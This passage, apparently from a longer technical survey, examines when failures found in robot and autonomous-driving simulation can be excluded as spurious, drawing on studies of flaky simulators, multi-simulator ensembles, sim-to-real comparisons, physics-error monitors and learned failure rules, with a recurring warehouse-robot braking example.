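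Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images weakens the attacks. They conclude that developers can reliably run adversarial tests in simulation alone, because no physical result was worse than its simulated counterpart. The data don't support a conclusion that strong. All 12 of DAVE-2's simulated laps had the highest possible severity score, so the physical laps could not have scored worse. Only four simulated laps were passes, far too few to show that simulation rarely misses an adversarial failure.

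The Leo Rover perturbations transferred much better. Sohail and colleagues had optimised each one across 51 representative camera images, much as Athalye and colleagues had used many viewpoints. Both methods succeeded, which suggests that a perturbation is more likely to work in the physical world if it works across many views, although the rover experiment did not test this directly.

None of this shows whether the disturbed images could occur in the real world. The car's movements and the camera noise were real, but Stocco and colleagues added their patterns in software after the camera had taken the picture. A noise patch that stays in one place in the image might represent dirt on the lens. A calculated change to every pixel probably requires an attacker with access to the image stream, so whether to exclude a failure it causes depends on whether the safety claim covers attackers.

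### The robot that dropped things too often

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), Webster, Western and colleagues traced simulated failures back to their causes. Their robot, BERT 2, picks up an object and carries it to a person. It lets go once its sensors indicate that the person is looking, has a hand in the right place and is pulling on the object. The researchers set a strict target of 95% successful handovers and a research-stage target of 60%.

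The researchers began with a formal model, a mathematical description that lets a computer check every sequence of events the model allows. The model gave a success rate of almost 100%. In simulation, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. The object slipped from the robot's grip in the other 20, a possibility the formal model had left out.

Webster and colleagues then had the physical robot grasp and carry the object 100 times. Its grip failed 3 times, compared with 20 in 100 in simulation. The simulated rate was a modelling error, because the simulator had been using placeholder values for properties such as the object's material and the strength of the robot's joints. Counting all 20 simulated failures would therefore have overstated the problem nearly sevenfold. But the physical robot did sometimes lose its grip, so excluding them all would have hidden a real fault.

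Next, ten volunteers each took the object from the robot ten times, and 88 of the 100 handovers succeeded. Of the 12 failures, two were grip failures, seven occurred because the pressure sensing missed a gentle pull, and three occurred because the tracking system lost the object's position. The simulator had shown neither kind of sensing failure. If the team had corrected only the simulator's overstated grip failure rate, the evaluation would have become less accurate. The team would have reported a success rate of about 97% and declared the 95% target met, although the physical robot fell seven percentage points short.

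Webster and colleagues corrected both kinds of error. They gave the simulator better physical values, made its tracking system misplace the object in 3.1% of readings, and lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error. In 500 new simulations, 87.8% of handovers succeeded and the grip failed in 1.6%. The success rate was close to the volunteers' 88%, as expected, because they had tuned the simulator to those same trials. They acknowledge that the rates for individual failures match less closely than the total.

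One of the 500 simulations ended in a failure that did not occur in any physical trial. The motion-planning module did not respond in time, and the robot's control program crashed because it had no instructions for handling that error. Webster and colleagues thought the simulation's computing load might have caused the delay, and that it might never occur on the physical robot. They still included the crash in their results as a cautious estimate of 0.2%.

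The team was right to keep the crash in the evaluation. If the physical robot crashed in 0.2% of handovers, 100 trials would have an 82% chance of showing no crash, and the team would need about 1,500 trials for a 95% chance of seeing one. The team also had better evidence than repeated trials could provide, because the simulator ran the robot's real control code. The error handling missing in simulation was therefore also missing on the physical robot. Only the frequency of the delay was in doubt, and the team could have tested its consequences by delaying the module's response on purpose.

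The same study shows that a robot can pass a requirement in simulation without being tested on it. One requirement limited the speed of the robot's hand within 10 centimetres of a person, but in 500 simulations the two never came that close. In the trials with volunteers, the limit applied 90 times. The robot obeyed it each time, although the simulations had given no evidence that it would.

### Arms, drones and legged robots

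Researchers working on other kinds of robot have tended to study different questions. The 60 paired trials with a robot arm described in the previous section compared average scores instead of tracing individual failures. *ROBOGATE* (2026) maps the conditions in which simulated robot arms fail to pick up and place objects, but acknowledges that these boundaries still need physical validation before they can be applied outside the simulator. It also cites earlier work suggesting that the factors behind a failure transfer better than the exact values at which failure begins. If that is right, a successful physical run just past the simulated threshold is not a good reason to exclude the failure. For example, if a simulated arm starts dropping objects at 2 kilograms, the team should also test heavier objects on the physical arm before rejecting the failure.

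The small drone study from the first section repeated individual faults in the field. For legged robots, *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* reports that engineers at ANYbotics judged the simulated failures to match ones they had seen on real robots. One said of the test generator, Surrealist, "I never saw a failure case that we did not yet see with Surrealist". That remark concerns recall, or how many real failures also turned up in simulation. It doesn't show how many simulated failures were false alarms, and it relies on an engineer's memory rather than on repeating the simulated tests on a physical robot.

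A team has extra reason to repeat passed simulation tests on a physical robot if the robot learned in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review of the subject, warns that control software can perform very well in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulator's physics. If the team tests the robot in the simulator where it learned, the same errors can help it pass.

### Replacing one simulated part at a time

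When a simulated failure does not recur on the physical machine, the team still has to find out why. Research on the sim-to-real gap is often little help with this. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) examined 235 studies of the gap, 94% of which reported some measurement or validation. Only 61 combined different kinds of measures, such as sensor accuracy and safety outcomes, and even these combinations do not establish which difference between simulation and reality changed a test's result.

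One solution is to replace the simulated parts in stages. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran matching scenarios with a small car in four ways. The first was fully simulated. In the second, a physical car drove around a room while its software received simulated images. Motion-capture cameras tracked the car 100 times a second so the simulator could draw the view from its actual position. The third, called mixed reality, inserted virtual obstacles into the car's real sensor data. The fourth was fully physical.

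If a failure disappears at the second stage, the simulated steering, braking or motion probably caused it. If it disappears at the third, the simulated images are more likely the cause. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that differences in perception changed the car's behaviour more than differences in its physical response did. Of the three methods, mixed reality came closest to the fully physical results and best reproduced physical failures. Their car was a scale model driven indoors, so the ranking may not hold for larger vehicles outdoors or in bad weather.

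Mixed reality would suit the warehouse team, which can't safely ask a worker to step out in front of a robot that may not stop. The team could run the physical robot down an empty aisle and insert a simulated worker into its sensor data. The braking, load and floor would all be real, as the argument about the brakes requires.

### What a clean physical run proves

A single physical failure in the right scenario shows that the robot can fail there. A clean run only limits how often it does. The zero-failure equation from the previous section, solved exactly for independent runs of one scenario, gives these limits:

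| Clean physical runs | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A robot that passes ten repeats without a failure could still fail about one time in four. In the fleet of 200 robots from the first section, a worker steps out suddenly about once every ten days. At a failure rate of 26%, the fleet would hit someone every five or six weeks. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. Fremont and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes per run, so testing a single scenario that many times would take 50 to 75 hours.

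The clean runs are stronger evidence against a real failure if that failure would occur often. Suppose the team considers the warehouse collision equally likely to be real or spurious. If a real collision would happen in 60% of physical runs, ten clean runs practically rule it out. If it would happen in only 5%, they lower the probability that it is real from 50% to 37%. Before repeating a failure physically, the team should therefore run the scenario many times in simulation to see how often it fails. The simulated rate may be wrong, but it gives the team a rough idea of how many physical runs it needs.

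The calculation also assumes that the physical runs recreated the scenario. In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, someone started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, and the car's starting position depended on GPS. For several runs, the researchers recovered the actual timings and simulated those instead of the planned ones. They did this to compare the paths of the real and simulated cars, but the same method is just as useful for checking whether a physical pass counts against a simulated failure. If the simulated robot also passes with the recovered timings, the physical test was easier than the original scenario, and passing it is no evidence against the original failure.

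The closest distance in a run is more informative than whether the run passed. One of Fremont and colleagues' marginal tests passed on all five track runs, but the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Five passes with that much spread are far less reassuring than five in which the car stopped in nearly the same place. The warehouse team should record how much room the robot had left on every run, because a series of clean runs that includes a gap of five centimetres is closer to confirming the simulated failure than refuting it.

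Physical runs with few or no failures are much stronger evidence against a simulated failure when the team has also found the error that produced it. Webster and colleagues could reject the simulator's 20% grip-failure rate because only three of 100 physical grasps had failed and the simulator contained placeholder values. After they replaced those values, the simulated rate fell to 1.6%. From the physical grasps alone, they would have known only that the failure was less common than the simulator suggested.

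## Repeat runs and second simulators as tests of realism

Repeating a failed scenario on the physical robot is expensive, so teams usually start by rerunning it in the same simulator or rebuilding it in another. If the failure doesn't recur, someone is likely to call it a glitch and propose excluding it, even though neither check involves the physical robot and a real fault can fail to reappear in both.

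### Verdicts that change between identical runs

Nejati counts flaky outputs among the main causes of spurious failures, but an earlier experiment from the same university suggests that most flaky failures should stay in the evaluation. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran 4,100 random driving tests ten times each. They used two common simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, and removed as much randomness as the settings allowed. Many tests still passed on some runs and failed on others.

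| Simulator and driving software | Tests | Highest share with a changed verdict | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 16% | Distance from fixed objects |
| CARLA, Pylot (several neural networks and a conventional controller) | 1,000 | 6% | Distance from other vehicles |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 100 | 40% | Staying in lane |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, small town | 1,000 | 74% | Distance from other vehicles |
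| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty road | 1,000 | 1% | Staying in lane |

The last two rows are for the same simulator and driving software. The 1% comes from an empty single-lane road, and the 74% from a town with a junction, other vehicles and fixed objects. A team therefore has to measure its own rate of flakiness rather than rely on a published one.

In 66 of the 1,000 Pylot tests, the car came too close to another vehicle on at least one of the ten runs. In 64 of those 66, it also passed at least once, so a team that kept only the failures that recurred on every run would keep two. Running each test once revealed 19 failures, which suggests that the 66 tests failed on about 29% of runs on average. At that rate, a single repeat would pass 71% of the time, and three repeats would all pass 36% of the time.

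The published counts for the other set-ups are harder to use in this way. With CARLA's autopilot, ten runs per test revealed 645 failures of the same requirement and single runs revealed none. These counts are hard to reconcile with the 66 changed verdicts that Amini and colleagues report for that requirement.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with a newer version of Transfuser. The number of violations changed between runs in 40 scenarios (31.3%). This criterion is broader than a changed verdict, because a car that hits one vehicle on the first run and two on the second has failed both times. At one four-way junction, however, the car crossed safely on some runs and hit a red car on others. It also got stuck facing the red car on some runs, and on at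 least one of those it then pushed forward and hit a motorcyclist as well.

A failure that recurs on every run can still be unrealistic. In the least consistent scenario of all, a software bug let the car drive through a street barrier, an impossible event, on all ten runs. Only the number of collisions the sensor registered varied, from zero to five.

Osikowicz and colleagues also ran 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, and got identical results every time. The scenarios and driving software were different from those they used with CARLA, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The identical results also don't make MetaDrive's failures more realistic, because a simulator with the wrong friction value will produce the same wrong collision every time. *SimFusion* lists MetaDrive among the low-fidelity simulators.

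### What the inconsistent runs looked like

Two of the researchers on the Amini study watched videos of 40 flaky tests, all from the first two set-ups in the table, and sorted them into three groups:

- **Broken physics:** one test (2.5%), in which the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground.
- **Unstable control:** 11 tests (27.5%), in most of which the car began turning around itself or suddenly drove onto the pavement.
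- **Normal scenes:** 28 tests (70%), in which, for example, the car hit another vehicle on some runs and missed it on others, or stopped at a red light and didn't always move off on green.

Amini and colleagues recommend excluding only the first group. They think engineers should investigate the other two, which they regard as meaningful scenarios that may reveal actual failures.

The percentages come from a narrow sample, because the researchers picked tests whose scores varied. A score such as the closest distance to another car could vary without changing the verdict. Every Pylot case was a normal scene, so the cases of broken physics and unstable control all came from tests of CARLA's own autopilot. Amini and colleagues attribute both problems to the simulator. However, the autopilot was also the system under test, and a developer evaluating an autopilot can't dismiss its instability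 as a fault of the test equipment.

In two of the 11 unstable cases, other cars became unstable and affected the car under test. The other cars are part of the simulator, so a developer can fairly argue for excluding these failures if real traffic could not behave that way. A rule for flaky failures therefore has to take into account which component was unstable.

### Why an intermittent failure may be a timing fault

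Amini and colleagues detected no randomness in the neural networks themselves, so they trace the variation to the simulator or to its exchange of data with the driving software. Images may reach the software at slightly different moments, for instance, and both simulators add random noise to each image. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest further causes:

- tasks that run at the same time and finish in a different order;
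- rounding errors in the arithmetic;
- code that follows the computer's clock instead of the simulated one;
- game engines designed for fast graphics rather than exact repetition.

Some of these causes occur only in simulation, but data can also arrive late on a physical robot. Suppose the warehouse robot is travelling at 2 metres a second when a worker steps out 0.9 metres ahead. The software normally takes 0.2 seconds to process the image and apply the brakes, and the robot then slows at 5 metres per second squared. It travels 0.4 metres during the delay and 0.4 metres while braking, so it stops 0.1 metres short of her. If the image arrives 0.1 seconds late, the robot needs another 0.2 metres to stop, so it hits her. If one image in five is late, this happens in about one run in five.

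As with the crash in the handover simulations, the simulator's computing load might have caused the delay. But the robot's computer also shares its time between tasks, so it could cause similar delays. The team can check by logging the delay on each failed run and measuring delays on the physical robot under full load. If 0.1 seconds is within the measured range, the failure counts, at a rate that depends on how often such delays occur.

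Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, studied two systems with different sources of randomness. One was a simulated Leo Rover, the small wheeled robot from the previous section. Its runs varied partly because of its neural network's response time and delays in ROS, the software that carries messages between a robot's components. Physical robots that use ROS can have such delays too. The other system was an industrial lift controller. Its simulator was deterministic, but the controller used a randomised method to assign lifts to passengers, so it would be wrong to blame the simulator for an intermittent failure.

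Valle and colleagues shortened failing tests by removing parts and checking, over repeated runs, whether the same failure still occurred. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals because they left out events that added irrelevant variation. A warehouse team could do the same with a ten-minute run that ends in the robot colliding with a worker. If the team repeats the whole run, the robot may reach the aisle a second early and miss her. Starting the run just before she steps out would better test whether the collision recurs.

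Discarding flaky tests is nevertheless an established practice. Amini and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Birchler and colleagues, who found that 1% to 5% of their lane-keeping tests were flaky and left them out of the results. That probably did little harm in a study about selecting tests efficiently. In a safety evaluation, the same percentages can exceed the whole failure rate. The 10,000-run campaign in the second section produced 40 failures, so discarding 1% of its scenarios (100) for inconsistency could remove every failure.

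It is safer to rerun the scenario and record how often it fails. A scenario that fails on three runs out of ten then adds 0.3 to the expected number of failures, instead of one or zero. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes a run. Some tests can be rerun more than others. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers that predicted, after a single run, which tests' results were likely to vary, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) between 82% and 96%. These predictions help in choosing which tests to repeat, but they are not evidence that a test's failures are unrealistic.

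### Searching for failures that several simulators share

A second simulator can expose defects that repeat runs can't, such as the barrier that the car drove through on every run. In an early comparison in 2020, Borg and colleagues tested a pedestrian detection system in two industrial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They found different safety violations in each and concluded that results from a single simulator might be unreliable.

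Biagiola and colleagues (2024) responded with a method called digital siblings. They ran a separate search for failures in each of two simulators, reran each search's tests in the other simulator, and prioritized the results on which both agreed. The combined results were better than either simulator's alone at predicting failures in a digital twin, a third simulation that stood in for the real vehicle. This is evidence that combining simulators can help, but much of the method's running time goes to developing tests that fail in only one of them.

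Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, address that problem by using two simulators throughout the search. Their method, MultiSim, looks for roads on which lane-keeping software drives out of its lane:

1. It generates 20 random roads, each described by the angles and lengths of its segments.
2. It drives the car along each road in both simulators and records the greatest distance between the car and the centre of the lane.
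3. It favours roads on which the car strays far in both simulators, by similar distances, and whose shape differs from earlier roads.
4. It combines and alters the favoured roads, adds some new random ones, and repeats the process for up to six hours.
5. It keeps the roads on which the car strayed more than 2.2 metres in both simulators.

The researchers then took a sample of these failures and ran each one five times in a third simulator. They called a failure "valid", or simulator-agnostic, only if it occurred on all five runs, and "invalid" otherwise. Across three lane-keeping systems and three pairs of simulators, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

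The share of valid failures varied widely around the average. With BeamNG and Donkey, a simulator for small self-driving cars, 98% or 99% of the failures were valid for two of the lane-keeping systems, but only about 25% were valid for the third. The comparison with single-simulator searches also favors MultiSim, because its failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, whereas failures from a single simulator had to recur in two. If each extra simulator independently confirmed 70% of failures, MultiSim would score 70% and a single-simulator search 49%, even if both were equally good at finding failures. Single-simulator searches generally found more failures in total, and for one lane-keeping system, the best of them found about as many valid failures as the best pair.

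The label "invalid" is more troubling for an exclusion decision than the scores. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure seen consistently in all three simulators is a true defect, and that other failures may come from a simulator's quirks. They didn't check either group on a physical car, so "invalid" means only that the failure did not recur consistently. A developer who read "invalid" as "unrealistic" would have no physical evidence for excluding more than half of the failures found in a single-simulator search.

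Sorokin and colleagues noticed, for example, that the car in a third simulator, Udacity, couldn't steer as sharply as the cars in the other two. They suggest that this explains many of the failures found only in Udacity. If the real car steers like the cars in the other two simulators, those failures are false alarms. But if its steering is as limited as the Udacity car's, the failures are realistic, and the other two simulators are both wrong even though they are the majority.

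Many disagreements may also reflect only small differences in the car's behaviour. Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree about, and the roads it identified fell mostly between the types that passed and the types that failed. With a limit of 2.2 metres, a car that strays 2.3 metres in one simulator and 2.1 in the other gets opposite verdicts for almost the same behaviour. As with physical repeats, a team should compare the distances as well as the verdicts.

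The researchers also used this classifier to skip any road with a predicted chance of disagreement above 70%. This saved simulation time, and for the weakest system it raised the share of valid failures from about 26% to 44%. In a safety evaluation, skipping roads this way would exclude scenarios before anyone had run them, so the log would contain no failure for a reviewer to re-examine.

### What an agreement rate measures

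*SimFusion* pairs a fast, crude simulator with a slow, detailed one and tries to use the detailed one only where needed. The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators of each pair and labelled each scenario by whether the verdicts agreed. They then trained a classifier to predict agreement from settings such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance. During the search, *SimFusion* runs a scenario in the crude simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, and in the detailed one otherwise.

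Within the same time limit, this method found on average 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, and the researchers confirmed all of them in the detailed simulator. Because that simulator was the reference, the results don't show how many of these failures would occur on a real road.

The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and 62.3% for the other, FrenetiX. Those figures might suggest that a second simulator is a reasonably good judge of the first. But both simulators failed the same scenario only 1.7% of the time. The published precision and recall figures are detailed enough to reconstruct the rest:

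| Result | Pair with lower agreement | Pair with higher agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both passed | about 61% | about 77% |
| Both failed | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Only the crude simulator showed a failure | about 24% | about 16% |
| Only the detailed simulator showed a failure | about 13% | about 5% |

Almost all the scenarios on which the two simulators agreed were passes. Because most scenarios passed, unrelated verdicts would still have agreed on about 67% of scenarios in the first pair and 78% in the second. The observed rates are no higher, so a failure in one simulator was almost no help in predicting whether the other would show one.

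A contradiction in the published results affects the last two rows. According to the text, failures that appeared only in the detailed simulator were much more common than the reverse, but the precision and recall figures imply the opposite. Those figures also imply that the lower agreement rate belongs to Autoware Mini, not FrenetiX. The comparison with chance holds either way, because it doesn't depend on which simulator or driving system each figure belongs to.

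Relying on a crude simulator's passes is risky because the same scenarios can fail in a more detailed simulator. In a further check, the researchers sampled scenarios that had passed in the crude simulator and that the search had never sent to the detailed one, and ran them there. In the detailed simulator, 20% failed in an emergency-braking test with a pedestrian, and 16% failed for FrenetiX.

One reason two simulators can disagree is that they give the software different inputs. The crude simulator for Autoware Mini provides the exact position of every obstacle, whereas the detailed one makes the software detect obstacles from simulated laser measurements. If the car hits a pedestrian because it detected her too late, the crude simulator can't reproduce the collision. A run without a collision there shows that the software brakes correctly when it is given her position. That helps to find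 the cause of the failure but doesn't justify excluding it.

### How simulators can agree and be wrong

Agreement between simulators is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. In the MultiSim study, Sorokin and colleagues used Udacity to confirm the failures that BeamNG and Donkey had found together, but Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine and treat vehicles as rigid bodies. Shared software doesn't guarantee agreement, since for one lane-keeping system only 55% of the failures found by BeamNG and Udacity recurred in Donkey. However, the researchers also gave all three simulators the same sunny weather and asphalt road, so a failure that needs a wet road could not have appeared in any of them.

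The warehouse robot's braking shows how this can mislead a team. The robot again travels at 2 metres a second, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and tries to slow at 5 metres per second squared. The worker steps out 0.9 metres ahead, onto a dusty patch of floor. The team runs the scenario in three simulators, invented for this example. The friction coefficient measures how well the tyres grip the floor, and multiplying it by gravitational acceleration (9.81 metres per second squared) gives the strongest possible braking.

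| Simulator | How it models braking | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The robot always slows exactly as commanded | 0.80 m | Pass |
| B | The tyres have a friction coefficient of 0.6 everywhere | 0.80 m | Pass |
| C | The coefficient drops to 0.3 on dust | 1.08 m | Collision |

Simulator A has no tyre forces. This simplification is common. The crude simulator for Autoware Mini, for example, moves the car with a kinematic model, which calculates motion without forces. Simulator B includes friction, but its coefficient of 0.6 allows braking of up to 5.9 metres per second squared, so the tyres never slip and the result is the same as in A. On the dust in simulator C, the tyres allow only 2.9 metres per second squared, and the robot needs 28 centimetres more to stop.

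Under a majority rule, the team would exclude the collision because the robot passes in two of the three simulators. But only C models the effect that caused the collision. Adding more simulators like A and B would increase the majority without adding any evidence about dust.

The same mistake can produce a false alarm that looks well confirmed. Suppose B and C both take a friction coefficient of 0.3 for the whole floor from the same faulty description of the robot, when its tyres actually achieve 0.6. Both simulators show a collision, which meets the definition of a simulator-agnostic failure for that pair, even though the physical robot would stop in time. Running each simulator a hundred times would not reveal the error.

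A failure that recurs in a second simulator is worth repairing early, because a quirk of one program is less likely to have caused it. If it doesn't recur, the team has to find out which difference between the simulators removed it. In this case, the team can raise the friction coefficient in C step by step until the collision disappears. To stop within 0.9 metres, the robot must slow at 4 metres per second squared or more, which requires a coefficient of about 0.41. The team could then justify excluding the collision by measuring the tyres' grip on the real floor and showing that it never falls below that value in the robot's intended operating conditions.

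## Automatic checks on scenarios, physics and verdicts

Software can test some of the grounds for exclusion as soon as a run ends, without a second simulator or a physical robot. It can check whether the scenario was possible, whether the simulated objects obeyed basic physics, and whether the oracle gave the right verdict. None of these checks can show that the physical robot would behave like its model. They also flag many runs in which the problem did not affect the outcome, so the team can use a flag to decide what to investigate, but rarely to decide whether to exclude a failure.

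### Rules learned from failing inputs

The simplest input check compares logged values with known limits, such as how fast a person can run. Often nobody has written the limits down. Jodat and colleagues therefore look for them in the test results, in four steps:

1. Run the system on random inputs and score how clearly it passed or failed each one. If failures are scarce, add inputs similar to the failing ones and run those too.
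2. Train several fast statistical models to predict the scores of new inputs, and run the slow simulation only when the prediction is too close to the pass mark to trust.
3. Learn if-then rules from all these results that describe where the failures lie.
4. Ask an expert, or consult the system's documents, to decide which rules describe spurious failures.

Jodat and colleagues tested this on 16 combinations of system and requirement. On new random inputs, the learned rules predicted the right verdict 83% of the time on average. They identified 88% of the failures (recall), and 72% of the inputs they predicted would fail did fail (precision). These figures measure how well the rules predict failure, but not how many of the predicted failures are spurious, which is what someone deciding on an exclusion needs to know.

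The autopilot example from the first section shows how the fourth step works. The requirement is that the aircraft reach a set altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. One learned rule predicts failure if, for the first 300 seconds, the pitch wheel stays at −28 or lower and the throttle at 0.1 or lower. The aircraft is then nose down with almost no power for that time, and has 200 seconds left to climb. According to the handbook for the aircraft, a De Havilland Beaver, the pilot must set enough throttle and the nose must not point down. Test flights that fit this rule break both conditions, so their failure is not evidence of a fault in the autopilot.

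The handbook supports the kind of condition in the rule but not its exact numbers. The learner put the boundary at −28 because that value separated the tests it was given, and a flight at −27 may be just as hopeless. A developer who wants to exclude these failures should therefore cite the handbook rather than the rule. Rerunning the flights with the nose level and enough power would also help, as with the impossibly fast worker in the first section.

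For the autopilot's three requirements, the method produced 56 rules with 100% confidence, meaning that every test meeting a rule's conditions had failed. Jodat and colleagues used the handbook to confirm that 47 of the rules describe spurious failures, but they could not settle the other nine, which may describe real faults. A program that excluded every failure matching a rule with 100% confidence would also have discarded the failures matching those nine.

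A perfect rule can just as easily describe a real hazard. In the braking example from the previous section, a learner would soon find the rule "if the worker steps out within 0.9 metres and the friction coefficient is below 0.4, then fail", and it would always be right. The collision would still be a real hazard in a warehouse with dusty floors.

The rules are more useful as a guide to what needs explaining. For the network system, an engineer with more than 25 years of experience approved all seven learned rules, but said there was one he could not have worked out himself, which predicts failure when three classes of traffic together exceed 75% of their combined maximum. This rule led to a search of the source code, which confirmed that these classes take priority over the rest. Jodat and colleagues suggest using the autopilot rule to build a safeguard against pilot error. The aircraft may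 lack such a safeguard even if the autopilot's control code is sound.

### A filter that removes scenes before the test

RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, excludes scenarios without using any learned rules. Before it tests a robot's control program in a scene, it runs a scripted demonstration that has the exact position of every object, and it skips the scene if the demonstration fails. This is sensible because a task that a script can't complete even with perfect information may be impossible.

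*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines 22 scenes that RoboTwin skipped in a task where the robot puts a can in a basket. In 16 of them, the simulator had flung the object away after a contact. When the researchers limited the force of these ejections, the demonstration succeeded in 13. So the task was possible in at least 13 of the 22 scenes, and RoboTwin had skipped them because of a simulator defect.

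RoboTwin skipped 968 scenes across all 50 tasks while completing 2,060 scored runs. If a scene is wrongly skipped, there is no failed run to review, as with the skipped roads in the previous section.

### Monitors for impossible physics

A physics engine moves objects in steps of a few milliseconds. When solid objects overlap, the engine pushes them apart, sometimes far too hard. Zhou and colleagues wrote a monitor called SimuGuard that records every step and looks for such pushes. In one run, the robot model LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres a second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

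Four kinds of check can expose this defect. The values below come from the same task, though not all from the same run.

| Check | What to compare | Result for the can |
|---|---|---|
| Interpenetration | Reported overlap with the actual positions | Median overlap of 21.5 mm, between parts typically 15 mm apart |
| Impossible acceleration | Change of speed in one step with a threshold of 0.35 m/s | 21.8 m/s |
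| Energy gain | Energy gained with what the robot and gravity supplied | 2.4 joules gained with no robot contact |
| Solver instability | Results under different solver settings | Ejection at 8.8 m/s by default, 16.8 m/s with more solver iterations, 0.14 m/s with a low cap on separation speed |

SimuGuard uses the acceleration check. Its threshold of 0.35 metres a second per step is about nine times the acceleration of gravity, and the object must also be moving faster than 0.5 metres a second soon after a contact. Two further comparisons exclude motion with an ordinary cause. The first is for dropped objects, which SimuGuard flags only if their speed exceeds 1.5 times what the fall would produce, or about 3 metres a second for a drop of 20 centimetres. The can would have had to fall 25 metres to reach 22 metres a second. The second excludes objects that move because the robot has pushed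 whatever holds them.

The warehouse team could write a similar check for braking. On the dusty patch in the previous section, two of the three simulators let the robot brake harder than dust allows, and in both it stopped in time. A check that compared braking with the available grip would flag those two passes but not the collision. The team would have to run it on every test, including the ones that passed, to catch them.

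### When a physics error doesn't matter

An impossible event during a run does not necessarily cause the result. Zhou and colleagues found objects sunk into the floor or table, by as much as 37.7 millimetres, in 650 of the 2,000 starting states stored in LIBERO, another benchmark. The physics engine pushed the objects out, and they came to rest before the robot moved. A robot model called π₀.₅ succeeded in 96.2% of 130 runs that began this way and in 94.8% of 270 runs that did not. A rule that excluded any run with an overlap would have discarded about a third of the starting states without good reason.

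The thresholds also worked much better in some simulations than in others. Five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events in the can task to be physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, only 26% and 30% of the flags that people checked were real errors. The depth of the overlap helped to separate real errors from false flags on RoboDojo, where 24 of 38 deep contacts were real errors, compared with only 8 of 62 contacts shallower than 3 millimetres. A team that adopts a published threshold should therefore check a sample of its own flags before using them to exclude anything.

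### Replaying, dropping or repairing

SimuGuard can reproduce a recorded run exactly and change one setting just before the error. Zhou and colleagues did this for five tasks in which a robot places objects in thin-walled containers or stacks bowls. They kept the robot's recorded actions and capped the speed at which the physics engine could push the object away at 1 metre a second. With the cap, 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 failures with an ejection became successes, and 10 of its 19 successes with an ejection became failures. In the original runs, some ejected cans had apparently landed back in the basket. The cap changed no outcomes in 133 runs without an ejection.

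The 19 failures that remained were not necessarily the robot's fault, because the cap only slows the push. In separate trials without a robot, the can still moved a median of 10 centimetres with the cap on, enough to spoil a placement. The recorded actions also cannot respond to an object that has moved.

The researchers then traced the false overlaps to a fixed threshold in the engine's collision code and reduced that threshold. New runs in the repaired engine are better evidence about the robots than the replays are. The researchers also tested a second robot model, HyVLA.

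| How the five tasks were scored | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|
| As the benchmark reported them | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Flagged runs replayed with the cap | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Flagged runs dropped | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| New runs in the repaired engine | 98 of 100 | 290 of 300 |

Zhou and colleagues recommend the replay figure as the best estimate when no repair is available. Yet for both models, the success rate in the repaired engine is much closer to the rate obtained by dropping the flagged runs. Exclusion probably worked well here because the typical ejection came after the robot had placed the object correctly. The researchers also dropped flagged successes, not just flagged failures. But if a defect occurred mainly in the hardest scenes, dropping the affected runs would make the robot look better than it is.

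A repair can introduce new errors. When Zhou and colleagues kept the cap on for whole runs, LingBot-VA's success rate on one basket task fell from 90% to 50%. The repair to the collision code barely changed results on 39 other tasks, where LingBot-VA succeeded 719 times in 780 runs with it and 721 times without it. A developer who blames a failure on a defect should also show that the repair does not affect unrelated scenarios.

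### Auditing the success checkers

An oracle can give the wrong verdict even when the physics is accurate. Developers of simulated benchmarks often test the oracle on a scripted demonstration, which shows only that it accepts one correct way of doing the task. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* presents SimAudit, a tool that looks for situations in which the oracle errs. A language model first writes down what must be true at the end, using only the task instruction, and then what the oracle accepts, using only the code. Where the two differ, it builds a test case in the simulator and runs the unmodified oracle on it. A second AI model, which never sees the code, judges from images of the scene whether the robot has done the task.

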